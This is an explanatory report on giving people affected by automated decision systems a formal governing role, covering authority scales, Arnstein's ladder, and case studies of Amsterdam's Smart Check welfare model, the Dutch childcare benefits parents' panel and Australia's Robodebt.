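# Giving people harmed by AI systems a formal role in governing them

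## What is a formal role for affected people, and how much authority can it carry?

Automated systems help decide who receives a welfare payment, which courier gets the next order, which posts a platform removes and which streets the police watch. The people affected usually have no part in choosing or running these systems, though some have gained a role through councils, committees, panels, works councils or board seats. A few of these bodies can delay a change until someone addresses their objection, but many can only comment. The question of how much authority affected people can have also arises at the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

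An affected group consists of the people whose income, liberty, safety or treatment depends on an automated system, whether or not it has harmed them yet. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system on them. If the deployer bought the system from a separate developer, it may not be able to change much of it.

A hypothetical food-delivery platform uses software that allows riders 40 minutes for a certain kind of trip, and the company wants to cut this to 34. Its riders work under algorithmic management, meaning software that assigns, times, prices, scores or disciplines work. A rider who is late too often risks deactivation, which means the platform suspends or closes their account and they can no longer work there. The six minutes might come from shorter waits at restaurants or from riders taking less care at junctions. Who may object to the new limit, and what must the company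 do when they object?

### Standing bodies and the things people confuse with them

A standing body is a council, committee or panel that continues after a single decision and can reconsider a system once it is in use. If a riders' council accepts the 34-minute limit in June and injuries rise in the November rain, it can put the limit back on the agenda. A one-off consultation ends once the platform has surveyed its riders and published a summary, before anyone has ridden under the new rule.

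A citizens' assembly picks its members by lot from the whole population, so it would contain few or no riders. *Civic Participation in the Datafied Society* (Hintz, Dencik and colleagues, 2022) covers British examples, including a 2019 citizens' jury in Manchester on AI in criminal justice, recruitment and healthcare. Lay people coped well with technical material and wrote detailed proposals. The assemblies tended to have the most direct effect when their brief was narrow, but a narrow brief also let the commissioning institution shape the agenda. None of the assemblies transferred decision-making power to citizens.

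A body whose members are chosen by lot can still have binding authority, since how it selects members and how much power it holds are separate design choices. Aytac's *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control* proposes randomly selected citizen boards inside the largest social media and search companies, with binding authority over their ranking and recommendation algorithms. Aytac contrasts these boards with proposed "Social Media Councils", which would seat civil society representatives and rely on voluntary compliance.

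An expert ethics board has a different gap. Its members may know statistics or law, but none of them rides under the limit. Gilman, in *Democratizing AI*, makes a similar complaint about the advisory councils and outside consultants that big technology companies have taken on. She argues that they do not empower the communities living with the technology, whatever they do for the technology itself.

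If the platform deactivates a rider for lateness and she wins an individual appeal, she gets her account back, but the 34-minute limit stays the same. For systems that cities use, *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) distinguishes notice, explanation and review, which protect individuals, from power over a system's objectives, data and permitted uses, which has to be collective. Enough successful appeals might embarrass the platform into changing the limit, but the people hearing them don't have to consider whether it is reasonable.

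### Who sits on the body

A rider who broke a wrist rushing to meet a deadline knows how the failure unfolded and what it took to get compensation, and has a claim to redress that a colleague who has never crashed lacks. But harm to the colleague can still be prevented, and many more riders are in his position. A panel made up only of past victims may understand the last failure very well but be no better than anyone else at anticipating the next one.

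Organisations that speak for either group (a union, a tenants' association, a disability charity) have staff, lawyers and knowledge that remains when individual members leave. They also have their own budgets and reputations to protect, and their active members may not resemble the people they speak for. Staff at the US housing department found this problem in 1968 when they studied residents' groups in its programme for poor neighbourhoods. Participants came mostly from the upwardly mobile working class, so their consent was little evidence of what the unemployed or the young thought.

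Affected people can also include those outside the workforce. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Participatory data stewardship* (2021) counts people affected by a use of data even when the data does not describe them, including groups missing from it. On the delivery platform, that would include pedestrians, who appear in no rider database but face the consequences on the pavement.

### A scale of authority

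Suppose the riders do have a council. What matters next is what the platform must do before the 34-minute limit takes effect.

At the lowest level of authority, affected people have only the right to be informed. Riders learn two weeks ahead that the limit is falling, and can adjust or quit. This right is weak on its own, but all the stronger ones depend on it, because a council with a veto but no data would have no basis for its votes.

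At the next level of authority, the council has a right to be heard. It can tell a manager that a 34-minute limit doesn't account for queues at popular restaurants, but the company can still put the limit into effect on Monday without breaking any rule.

A duty to reply strengthens an advisory role more than it may seem to, because the decision-maker must answer advice in writing and give reasons for rejecting it. The manager now has to write down why the queues do not matter, for example because the typical wait is three minutes. The company still gets its way, but the council has a factual claim that it can check against riders' own records, give to a journalist or raise again in a year.

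Under a consultation precondition, a decision is not valid until the decision-maker has consulted a named body. If the platform skips the council, the new limit has no legal force, and a rider penalised under it can argue this in court. The council has power only over procedure and timing, because the platform may proceed exactly as planned once it has listened. However, delay costs money, which can be enough reason for the platform to bargain.

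Co-determination is the legal right of workers' representatives to stop management from acting on a matter until the two sides agree or an arbitrator decides. The right usually belongs to a works council, which the employees of a workplace elect and whose powers the law sets. The platform and the council might agree on 37 minutes, excluding waits at restaurants. Because employees elect the council, riders whom a platform treats as self-employed may have no way to use the right.

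The highest level of authority is the power to stop a running system. If injuries rise, the council can restore the 40-minute limit itself. Co-determination over new decisions may not include this power, because it applies when management proposes something, and a harmful system can run for years without anyone proposing a change. Mushkani's definition of a civic "right to AI" explicitly includes the authority to "contest, revise, and decommission" systems.

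Real arrangements combine these steps. For instance, a law might make consultation a precondition without requiring a reply. People also win without a formal role. In 2019 a Brooklyn landlord told the tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers that facial recognition would replace their keys. As Gilman recounts, they protested, hired lawyers and filed a formal complaint, and the landlord dropped the plan. A formal role spares people from fighting that battle each time, but it may give them less than they would have won by fighting.

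### Arnstein's ladder

Researchers who grade participation in AI still borrow from an article about American cities, *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969). Its examples come from three federal programmes: urban renewal, which cleared and rebuilt city districts; the anti-poverty programme; and Model Cities, which paid for plans to revive poor neighbourhoods. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities at the Department of Housing and Urban Development. According to the American Planning Association's *Building That Well-Known Ladder of Citizen Participation*, the ladder grew out of a technical bulletin that she and her colleagues wrote there, using their own observations and interviews with programme directors.

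Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation has eight rungs. On the bottom two (manipulation and therapy), officials try to "educate" or "cure" the people they have invited instead of letting them participate. Arnstein calls the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because people may hear, speak and even advise, but the powerholders keep the right to decide. On the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control), residents negotiate as equals, hold most of the seats or run the programme themselves.

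Arnstein's ladder measures only how much power citizens have over the final plan or programme, so attendance does not count. At one New Haven meeting, residents had not helped write the funding proposal, but officials asked a large and mostly hostile crowd to vote on it by raising their hands if they favoured a health clinic. Arnstein classes this as a misuse of consultation.

New Haven's residents went on to demand control and won much of it. A neighbourhood corporation received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant and held 11 of the 21 seats on the board that reviewed its plan. In Philadelphia, residents held only five of eleven seats but had a stronger procedural right, because the city's agency could not send a plan to the city council until the residents' organisation had reviewed it and the two sides had settled their differences by negotiation. This arrangement falls between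 a consultation precondition and co-determination. In both cities the elected council kept a final veto under federal law. Arnstein counted about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities as sharing power to any significant degree, and all but one of them did so after angry demands from residents.

She acknowledged that the ladder treats residents and officials as two solid blocs, when each side has its own factions, and that the real world might have 150 rungs. She also acknowledged that it does not analyse the obstacles to climbing, such as racism and paternalism among officials, or the difficulty of organising a representative group among people who have good reason to expect nothing. A further limit, which matters for automated systems, is that the ladder grades people's power over a result but not the quality of the result. A riders' council with full control of delivery times would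 be on the top rung even if the limits it set drove half the restaurants off the platform.

### Recognising tokenism and capture

Tokenism means giving people a visible place in a process without the means to affect its result. One sign is that they are consulted late. Philadelphia first showed community leaders its application, more than 400 pages long, at a hastily called meeting where it wanted their endorsement. Another sign is an explanation too technical for participants to use. In Providence, Rhode Island, Black residents asked why the white half of a neighbourhood would get four small playgrounds and theirs only two. An official answered with a long technical account of costs per square foot, and the residents' representatives endorsed the plan. Mushkani sees the AI equivalents in user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports that give people no enforceable right to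 influence decisions.

The clearest sign that a formal role carries little authority is that nobody can name a decision it changed. This test is imperfect, because a body might have agreed with sensible proposals, so the written rules are worth checking too. The housing department's 1968 study found that some residents attended three to five meetings a week without knowing their minimum rights under the programme.

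A body is captured when it comes to serve the organisation it exists to check, often through funding, the selection of its members or dependence. On the delivery platform, signs of capture would be that the company picks the council's members, that it sees the council's reports before the riders do, and that the council spends more time explaining the company to riders than explaining riders' concerns to the company. Arnstein describes advisory committees on which officials persuaded the citizens, who merely lent their names. She also writes that some mayors boasted in private of hiring militant Black leaders to silence them while ruining their standing in the community.

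When a body takes money from the institution it bargains with, that is a warning sign but not proof that it lacks independence. Philadelphia's residents' organisation took more than $20,000 a month from the agency it was bargaining with, but it spent the money on its own organisers, planners and technicians, and it answered to a federation of neighbourhood groups. Whether the funder can cut or redirect the money when the body objects is a better test of independence than who the funder is.

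The two failures can occur separately. A token panel may stay independent and achieve nothing, while a works council with full co-determination rights may approve whatever management proposes. But each failure makes the other more likely, and Mushkani cites planning scholars who warn that participation without enforceable authority is easy to capture.

### Reasons for giving affected people a role

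The most modest argument is that people who live with a system know about harms its designers miss. Gilman describes Joe Clark, who lost a food-service job during the pandemic and applied for unemployment insurance. The state's website required documents to prove his identity but did not fully work on a smartphone, which he, like a third of low-income people, used to get online. She also describes Nancy Morrell, a paid carer for her disabled sister. A mandatory app for tracking home-care visits locked her out for weeks, delayed her pay and made her clock in and out as often as four times a day. If a few users had been involved in the design of each system, they could have spotted these problems early.

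Sometimes designers don't understand the problem itself. Planners in Denver's Model Cities programme assumed that residents who shopped at overpriced local stores needed consumer education. The residents explained that the storekeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, which hardly anyone else nearby would do. The planners dropped the classes and agreed to create credit institutions. This was only consultation, well down Arnstein's ladder, and it worked. Such knowledge is a reason to hear people early and take them seriously, but a deployer could argue, with some justice, that good user research would supply it without giving anyone a veto.

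A case for more authority needs a different basis, usually the all-affected principle, which holds that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, traces it to a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all". The principle is appealing here because companies make decisions outside the usual democratic channels. Fung, in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, observes that even a perfectly responsive state would leave citizens exposed to corporations whose actions they can do little to influence. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies the principle to systems that affect access to loans and university places.

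The problem with this principle is that almost everything affects almost everyone. The 34-minute limit affects riders, restaurants, hungry customers, pedestrians and couriers at rival firms. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle, taken literally, would give everybody a vote on everything. Warren would count only essential interests, those that bear on a person's ability to direct and develop their own life, and would give people a stronger claim the more a decision affects them. By that measure, a rider's livelihood and physical safety count heavily, while a customer's six minutes count for very little. Pedestrians are harder to place because their interest in not being hit is as essential as any, but the extra risk to each one is small.

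A rival view, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to those whom a decision binds. It would give riders a say but not pedestrians. But Goodin shows in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that the principle is not much narrower than its rival when applied to states, because states now write laws on matters such as terrorism and counterfeiting that bind foreigners abroad.

*Who Should Decide?* (2024) offers a deeper objection. Rejected job candidates are among the people a hiring decision affects most, yet nobody thinks they should sit on the panel. On this view, being affected is often a reason for others to weigh your interests, but much less often a reason to give you a share of the decision. On the scale of authority, this is the difference between being heard and co-determination. Riders can reply that a candidate meets the employer once, whereas they take the platform's orders all day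 under threat of deactivation, which looks a good deal like subjection. But the chapter would not accept subjection as a general rule either. On its view, authority should be divided in whichever way best serves the values behind the particular practice, which for deliveries presumably include the riders' safety as well as speed.

In practice, someone also has to decide who counts as affected. If the deployer decides, it chooses who gets to criticize it.

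The remaining argument is about keeping promises. Suppose the platform promises riders that delays at restaurants will never count against them. Staff could check whether this holds, but they work for the managers who made the promise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) takes three conditions of accountability from the scholar Bovens: information, debate and judgment. It rates an arrangement as failing if any one is absent. To meet all three, the riders' council would need access to the penalty records, a chance to question a manager about them, and some consequence if the promise is broken.

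This argument also favours standing bodies in particular, because promises may be broken some time after they are made. A 1969 review of Model Cities in the north-eastern United States, which Arnstein quotes, found that planners had given little or no thought to how residents would keep any influence once the plans went into effect. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) finds a similar gap in frameworks for responsible AI, which call for documentation, impact assessments and monitoring but rarely provide a way to tie what communities say to changes in the system.

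### Union agreements and the origins of participatory design

In computing, the idea that users should help shape a system began with that kind of binding commitment. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) traces participatory design, the practice of designing technology with the people who will use it, to labour movements that treated design as a matter of power and negotiation.

In the early 1970s the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard to study the planning and control systems arriving in its members' factories. Local union branches did much of the investigating. Agreements with employers followed, including a national one in 1975, which gave workers a right to information about new computer systems in language they could understand and let them elect their own representatives on data questions. Projects in Sweden and Denmark took up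 the approach. From 1981 the UTOPIA project, with the Nordic graphic workers' unions, went further by having newspaper workers help design new page-making tools, trying out ideas on cheap mock-ups before anyone wrote the software. The workers had the support of a union and, in many workplaces, an agreement that management had signed.

The design methods seem to have spread more widely than the agreements. Mushkani catalogued 131 participatory AI projects from public documents and classed 39 as community-led, 26 as co-design, and only three as co-governance. The catalogue is incomplete because it relies mainly on English and German sources. But it includes only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, so co-governance was rare even with the most token exercises excluded. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) cites a survey of more than 80 papers that did not apply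 this filter and found that most projects only consulted people.

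## Did a council of welfare claimants change Amsterdam's fraud-detection algorithm?

Amsterdam presented a fraud-detection model to a standing body of welfare claimants and their advocates while staff were still building it. The claimants got variables removed, including age. They also told the city to abandon the project, but it continued for another twenty months, until a live trial went badly.

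### What the model did

In 2019 Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch), a model to select new welfare applications for investigation, which caseworkers were already doing by hand. Journalists from MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports reconstructed what followed in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, while applicants wait for money. According to the city's figures, more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing.

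Officials wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases they investigated. They projected that the model would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. They also knew the risks, since an algorithm had played a part in the national childcare benefits scandal.

Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It learned from about 3,400 past investigations which characteristics tended to accompany problems, and gave each new application a risk score. Staff could see which characteristics had raised a score. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's official entry in the public Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and someone in another department would decide on the benefit.

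The training data was weak because it covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' technical audit, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, found that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy". In practice, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation, so the model could have learned caseworkers' habits along with any real signs of error.

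### The Participation Council's legal standing

The claimants' body was the Participation Council (Participatieraad), which got its powers from a city ordinance, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015). It had at most 15 seats. At least a third were for individual claimants, and the rest were for organisations that represented claimants, including unions, with one seat each.

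The council could advise on the preparation, execution and evaluation of welfare policy, whether or not it was asked. It met the department's director every two months and the responsible alderman, a member of the city's executive, twice a year. The executive had to weigh the council's advice "expressly" when making decisions. This gave the council slightly more authority than a right to be heard, but the ordinance gave it no veto and did not require the executive to reply. If the council took more than four weeks to answer a request for advice, or eight with an extension, the executive would make the decision without considering its advice.

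The council was only partly independent of the city. The executive appointed its members, but normally had to choose people the council had nominated. The city paid for the council and supplied its secretary. The ordinance also required the executive to ensure that the welfare department did not treat claimants worse for serving on the council, which matters when members depend for their income on the organisation they criticise.

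### The advice of March 2022

City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, explaining its purpose, its data and their analysis of bias. Two more meetings followed. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had helped found Women on Welfare in the 1970s, told the journalists that members distrusted the plan from the start. She said they wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?"

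In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project. The city's own account, published on its research platform Openresearch.amsterdam, lists three objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat year of birth as a sign of possible fraud. It thought the city was processing too much personal data to find a small number of irregular applications. It also objected to the city using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

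The developers acted on the first objection. They dropped age and other variables that might introduce bias, and used fewer variables overall. Both the city and the journalists credit the council with these changes, so the claimants demonstrably affected at least one decision. But the council had asked for the project to end, and the city in effect treated its advice as a list of design improvements. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the model. After failing to stop the project, the council withdrew from the process.

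### Was the screening proportionate?

The council's letter put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3% and called the algorithm "disproportionate" on that basis. Out of 1,000 applications, then, 30 are fraudulent and 970 are not. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a screening method catches 80% of the fraudulent ones. It finds 24 and misses six. The number of honest people it sends to investigators depends on how often it flags them by mistake:

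| Honest applicants flagged by mistake | Honest people investigated | Fraudulent applications found | Share of investigations that find fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 | 24 | just over half |
| 5% | 49 | 24 | a third |
| 10% | 97 | 24 | a fifth |

There are so many honest applicants that even a low error rate leads to many pointless investigations. Catching every fraudster would add only six cases to the 24, whereas cutting the share of honest applicants wrongly flagged from 10% to 5% would spare 48 people an investigation.

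The city could have replied in two ways. One is that Smart Check looked for incorrect applications of all kinds, which are presumably more common than fraud, and that an honest mistake can leave someone with a debt to repay. This is fair, but it may not change the numbers much. If caseworkers flagged 70 applications in 1,000 and fewer than half of the investigations found anything, they confirmed at most about 35 problems.

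The other reply, in the city's register entry, is that the model should be compared with caseworkers, who screen every application anyway. A better screen would mean fewer needless investigations. Suppose the caseworkers perform as in the middle row of the table, which gives 73 investigations per 1,000 applicants, close to their actual rate. A model that made a fifth fewer mistaken flags would spare about ten of those 1,000 people an investigation, but the city would give all 1,000 a risk score based on their personal data.

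Reasonable people could accept or reject that trade-off, and the applicants who would live with it seem well placed to judge it. The trade-off also has little to do with bias, because a model that treated every group the same could still intrude on too many people for too little gain. Neither removing age nor any later correction for nationality therefore addressed this part of the advice.

### Bias found, corrected and found again

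In May 2022, two months after the advice, the city ran the model on applications from the previous year, with no consequences for the applicants. It measured bias by comparing the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's pattern.

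The team knew the project would end if it could not fix this, so it reweighted the training data. It gave less weight to past cases that had deserved investigation if they involved non-Western nationals, and more if they involved Western nationals. It did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. The gap between the nationality groups almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking applications for scrutiny.

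The reweighting corrected for nationality only. Lighthouse Reports found that the model, which already treated full-time parents worse than other applicants, treated them even worse afterward. The city told the journalists that it had not looked at whether applicants had children. The city also had to choose between fairness measures, because evening out the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged made the groups less equal in the chance that a given flag was a mistake. Claimants might have had useful views on which groups to check and which measure to use, but by then they had, understandably, withdrawn.

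Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been informally advising the city, criticized the correction. He wrote to officials that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in particular postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The city went ahead with a live pilot.

The pilot ran from April to August 2023 according to the city, April to July according to the register, and June to August according to Lighthouse's audit. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. According to the journalists, it flagged more people than before and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch nationals faring worse than others.

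The city said that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method" and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' account of the model's performance is more convincing, because Lighthouse used counts supplied by the city and published its analysis. The two accounts of bias differ less than they seem to. The 22% gap among the flagged part of 1,600 applications may be based on fairly small numbers, and Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate.

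Lighthouse's audit suggests that the city had set the score for triggering an investigation too low, and that raising it would have reduced the number of flags. The reversal in bias was harder to explain. De Koning and others on the team wanted about another year to work on the model.

### Who ended the project?

They did not get them. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council he had decided to stop the pilot. The city council backed him on 17 April 2024, after a committee had seen the final evaluation and the parties GroenLinks and D66 had asked for a technical session.

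Two published dates for these events are wrong. The city's account places the committee's discussion of the final evaluation in February 2023, before the pilot had begun, so the discussion must have been in February 2024. According to *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports' summary of the investigation, the city shelved the project in autumn 2024, but Lighthouse's audit, the longer article and the city all give late November 2023.

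The city says participation was "crucial" in the development phase and that the elected councillors' concerns "reflected those of the Participatieraad" (Participation Council). The concerns did match, but that does not show that the claimants' advice led to Groot Wassink's decision. The city says he made it because nobody could be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. He later told the city council that he would have struggled to justify a pilot showing "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. He does not cite the Participation Council in either account.

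The pilot data probably mattered most. When the city launched the pilot, it had known of the claimants' council's objections for a year, and de Zwart had warned it too. If the results had been good, the same advice probably wouldn't have stopped the model afterwards. De Zwart is more likely than the claimants' council to have influenced the final decision, because he repeated his recommendation to officials and the city council in early November 2023, weeks before the decision, when the pilot results supported him. But his earlier warning had failed, which suggests that the results made his argument persuasive.

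The elected councillors formally voted almost five months after the alderman's announcement, so the vote cannot have caused it. But their likely reaction clearly mattered to him. They had learned of the project only in March 2023, and Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing them when they should have been asking them. The claimants can take credit for changing the model, but their part in ending it was at most indirect. They had put the concerns on record early, and politicians later came to share them.

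The council had predicted that the system would discriminate and bring a poor return. The pilot confirmed much of both predictions, after the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. A duty to reply would have forced the executive to answer the 3% argument in 2022, when the project was cheaper to abandon.

### "Too much emotion"

De Koning doubts that the council would ever have supported Smart Check. He told the journalists that "there was too much emotion in that group" about the whole benefits system, and that its members were afraid of another scandal. If he is right, consulting the council could not tell developers much about whether this model was better than the last, because its members would have rejected any model.

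He may well be right about the outcome, since Van der Vliet herself says everyone was against the plan from the start. But refusal is a legitimate answer when a city asks whether to do something, and if Amsterdam would accept only approval or suggestions for improvement, it wasn't really asking that. The council also gave reasons that anyone could check. It named a variable, which the developers agreed to remove, and cited a fraud rate to support its argument. Members who had lived through decades of welfare investigations no doubt felt strongly about them, but they also knew what an investigation does to a household. And claimants weren't alone in fearing a scandal, given the alderman's own explanation for stopping.

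A more serious complaint is that rejecting the algorithm left a flawed system in place. The city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet replied that the council had always said the existing process was discriminatory. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025, when the journalists published.

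The claimants also had other priorities. Van der Vliet and fellow advocates wanted the city to address rising living costs, the burden of documenting every change in a claimant's circumstances, and officials' distrust. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The consultation gave claimants much less say over which problem to solve than over the tool the city had already chosen to build.

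### The council's abolition and replacement

On 12 December 2023, about two weeks after Groot Wassink stopped the pilot, the executive proposed abolishing the Participation Council. The elected city council agreed on 24 January 2024, so the claimants' body no longer existed when the city council voted on Smart Check that April. The repeal (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) gives only a one-sentence explanation, that an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly. No source links the proposal to the end of the pilot, despite the timing, and the executive had just done what the Participation Council wanted, which makes retaliation seem less likely.

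For the next year the city consulted claimants' organisations without an ordinance, although national welfare law requires city councils to adopt one. On 29 January 2025, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) created a replacement advisory council of six to twelve members. Its provisions hint at what went wrong with the old council, which may have been overworked, divided or both. City staff now do much of the administrative work, including drafting the council's advice according to its wishes, and an independent chair mediates disputes between members.

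As before, the executive must expressly consider the new body's advice but can reject it. The new body depends more on the city, however. The executive chose all the first members and appoints the chair, and its nominees fill half of the selection committee for later vacancies. It can also remove a member for "weighty reasons" without a request from the council. The ordinance omits the old annual budget and the old protection for claimants who serve. It also bars everyone who sat on the Participation Council, so the people who opposed Smart Check cannot return. The official reason is to give others a turn, but the old rules already limited members to two terms, and the ban also covers those who had served only one.

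In October 2025 an amendment by Gemeente Amsterdam (2025) widened the membership again, opening seats to former claimants, professionals and volunteers whom the executive considers to have relevant experience. The city argued that a broader mix would give better advice. The target is now at least six members who are either claimants or representatives of claimants' organisations. This target could be met without any claimants, whereas the 2015 ordinance had reserved at least five seats for them.

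## What role have victims been given after an automated system failed them?

Amsterdam asked claimants about its model before using it on anyone. More often, officials turn to affected people after a scandal, when the urgent question is how to compensate them. A role in redress gives victims a say in repairing the damage from a past system, such as who qualifies for money, what proof they need and how officials write to them. Having a say in whether and how an organisation uses a system from now on is a separate role, in deployment. A panel that has improved compensation letters, for example, may have no right to see the next risk model.

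### The Dutch parents' panel

The Dutch government used an algorithm to build risk profiles meant to expose fraud in childcare benefits. According to the Pulitzer Center article, over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The affair brought down the government in 2021. The algorithm was only part of the problem. In *Lessen voor de doorontwikkeling Oudercommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag*, an evaluation of the parents' panel, Kalf and Smit (2024) blame a strict fraud policy that ran from 2004 to 2019. Parents had to repay too much, fell into debt and in some cases lost their jobs, their homes or custody of their children. By May 2022 the panel put the number of victims above 50,000.

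The panel first met in May 2020, at the request of the junior finance minister, Alexandra van Huffelen. Some parents volunteered, and others came through an association of parents with children in childcare. The panel's early work was mostly on wording. According to notes from the first meeting published by UHT (2020), the agency that carries out the redress, parents pointed out that a film showed someone ticking boxes on paper with a finger, and the agency agreed to use a pen instead. Parents also said the word "advance" was painful to people the state had chased for repayments, and the agency promised to check whether it could drop this legal term.

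The parents' panel had no legal basis at that stage, while an advisory council of administrators was given one by royal decree. In June 2020 a member of parliament asked the government to admit that it had described the two bodies' advisory task in the same words. According to the records of the Tweede Kamer (2020), the lower house, the government answered that parents advise from a different perspective. Parliament then wrote the panel into law, and it became the Parents' Committee (Oudercommissie).

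The *Instellingsregeling Oudercommissie kinderopvangtoeslag* (Staatscourant, 2021) sets out the parent committee's powers. The committee has at least eight members, all of them parents receiving help through the redress operation. It may advise on the operation's policy, legal aspects, execution and communication, whether or not it is asked. The minister has to respond to the advice, and both are published on a public website. Amsterdam's claimants had no such right to a reply. In the explanatory note, the government promised that responses would address the points parents raised. The minister appoints the members and supplies the secretariat, but the secretariat answers only to the committee's chair.

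Ouderpanel's *Open brief Trouw* (2022), a letter to a national newspaper, lists what the panel achieved in two years. The panel pressed for an emergency fund, which parents used thousands of times in the first year. It also wrote to ministers on behalf of two victims' children, and believed that this letter helped bring about a separate compensation scheme for children. Members commented on perhaps a hundred draft letters and helped to resolve hundreds of individual cases. This is the panel's own account, but the rest of the letter is angry, and the panel had little reason to flatter the government.

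The panel's members described themselves as tired, angry and exhausted. They were angry mainly about delay. The government had promised the children's scheme for around December 2021, but in May 2022 the panel learned that it would start in December 2022 at the earliest. Children who had advised on the scheme had heard nothing for a year. The committee that assessed further damages would pay one parent's dental costs only with written proof that their teeth had been in order before 2009. Even so, the members wrote that officials had always listened to them and had changed course often enough to make the work worthwhile.

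### How well did the duty to reply work?

The rules set no deadline for a reply. In June 2022 the panel sent unsolicited advice about the damages committee. The minister's answer, Ministerie van Financiën's *advies Ouderpanel Commissie Werkelijke Schade* (2022), is dated 8 December, more than five months later. That is a long time to leave a disputed procedure in place for parents waiting to hear about compensation. In its report on that quarter, the Ouderpanel asked for timely, substantive replies.

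The agency published a table of the panel's advice, with columns for what it had followed, what it had not, and why. The table shows how a decision-maker can partly follow advice. For example, the panel had asked for a clear letter of apology without the word "fraudster". The agency replied in the table (UHT, 2022) that the apology did not contain the word, but that a separate statement declaring the parent "not a fraudster" did. The written reply makes it much easier for readers to judge whether the agency met the request.

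Kalf and Smit interviewed nearly all the members, as well as officials and others who dealt with them. They concluded that the ministry did not follow the committee's advice often enough, although people outside the committee rated the quality of the advice highly. The ministry usually consulted the parents just before a decision, when little could still change. Although the ministry had a duty to reply, members said they heard which advice it had rejected but not why. Almost all the outside partners warned the committee against becoming a token body that officials consult only to show they have done so.

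The evaluators also reported that members could be fierce, that some officials dreaded meetings and that early advice relied heavily on members' own cases. They recommended training in communication and in how policy is made, some of which members had requested themselves. This might well help, but it places much of the burden on the victims, even though the ministry controls the timetable. Understanding how policy is made doesn't let parents influence decisions that officials have already taken.

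The committee was still being consulted late after the evaluation. On 11 November 2025, the government announced that a new portal for claiming further damages would open on 25 November, and a new claims route a week later. The committee's letter responding to a request for advice on this phase (Oudercommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, 2025) is dated 20 November, nine days after the announcement, and the portal opened on schedule.

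That summer the government had also changed the committee's rules, in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën van 15 juni 2025 tot wijziging* (2025). New members serve for two years, renewable once, and the minister can now dismiss any member for unsuitability, incompetence or other "weighty" reasons. Previously, an appointment could end early only at the member's own request. The government says the committee asked for the changes and that similar bodies have the same dismissal rule. Both points make it less likely that the government meant to weaken the committee, but members who fall out with a minister are now at greater risk of dismissal.

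None of these changes extended the committee's remit beyond redress. Its members told Kalf and Smit that they could help the government learn how to prevent another scandal, but the rules give them no right to examine a new fraud model before the state uses it on other parents. The committee has some influence over the systems that deliver compensation, such as the portal.

### Robodebt and consultation before the next project

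Australia's Robodebt scheme used much simpler arithmetic than a risk-profiling algorithm. Benefit recipients report their income every fortnight because their payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight, but the tax office holds annual figures. Robodebt divided a person's annual income evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported.

Suppose a casual worker earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the second half and truthfully reports earning nothing. Averaging spreads her wages over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each one, including those when she was unemployed. The system treats this as undeclared income and calculates a debt. To clear herself, she needs payslips that may be several years old.

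The method works only for people with steady earnings, but many people claim benefits because their earnings are not steady. Kersing's *The Digital Welfare State* reports that more than half a million recipients received incorrect demands. Casual workers on benefits would probably have spotted the flaw quickly if they had been consulted.

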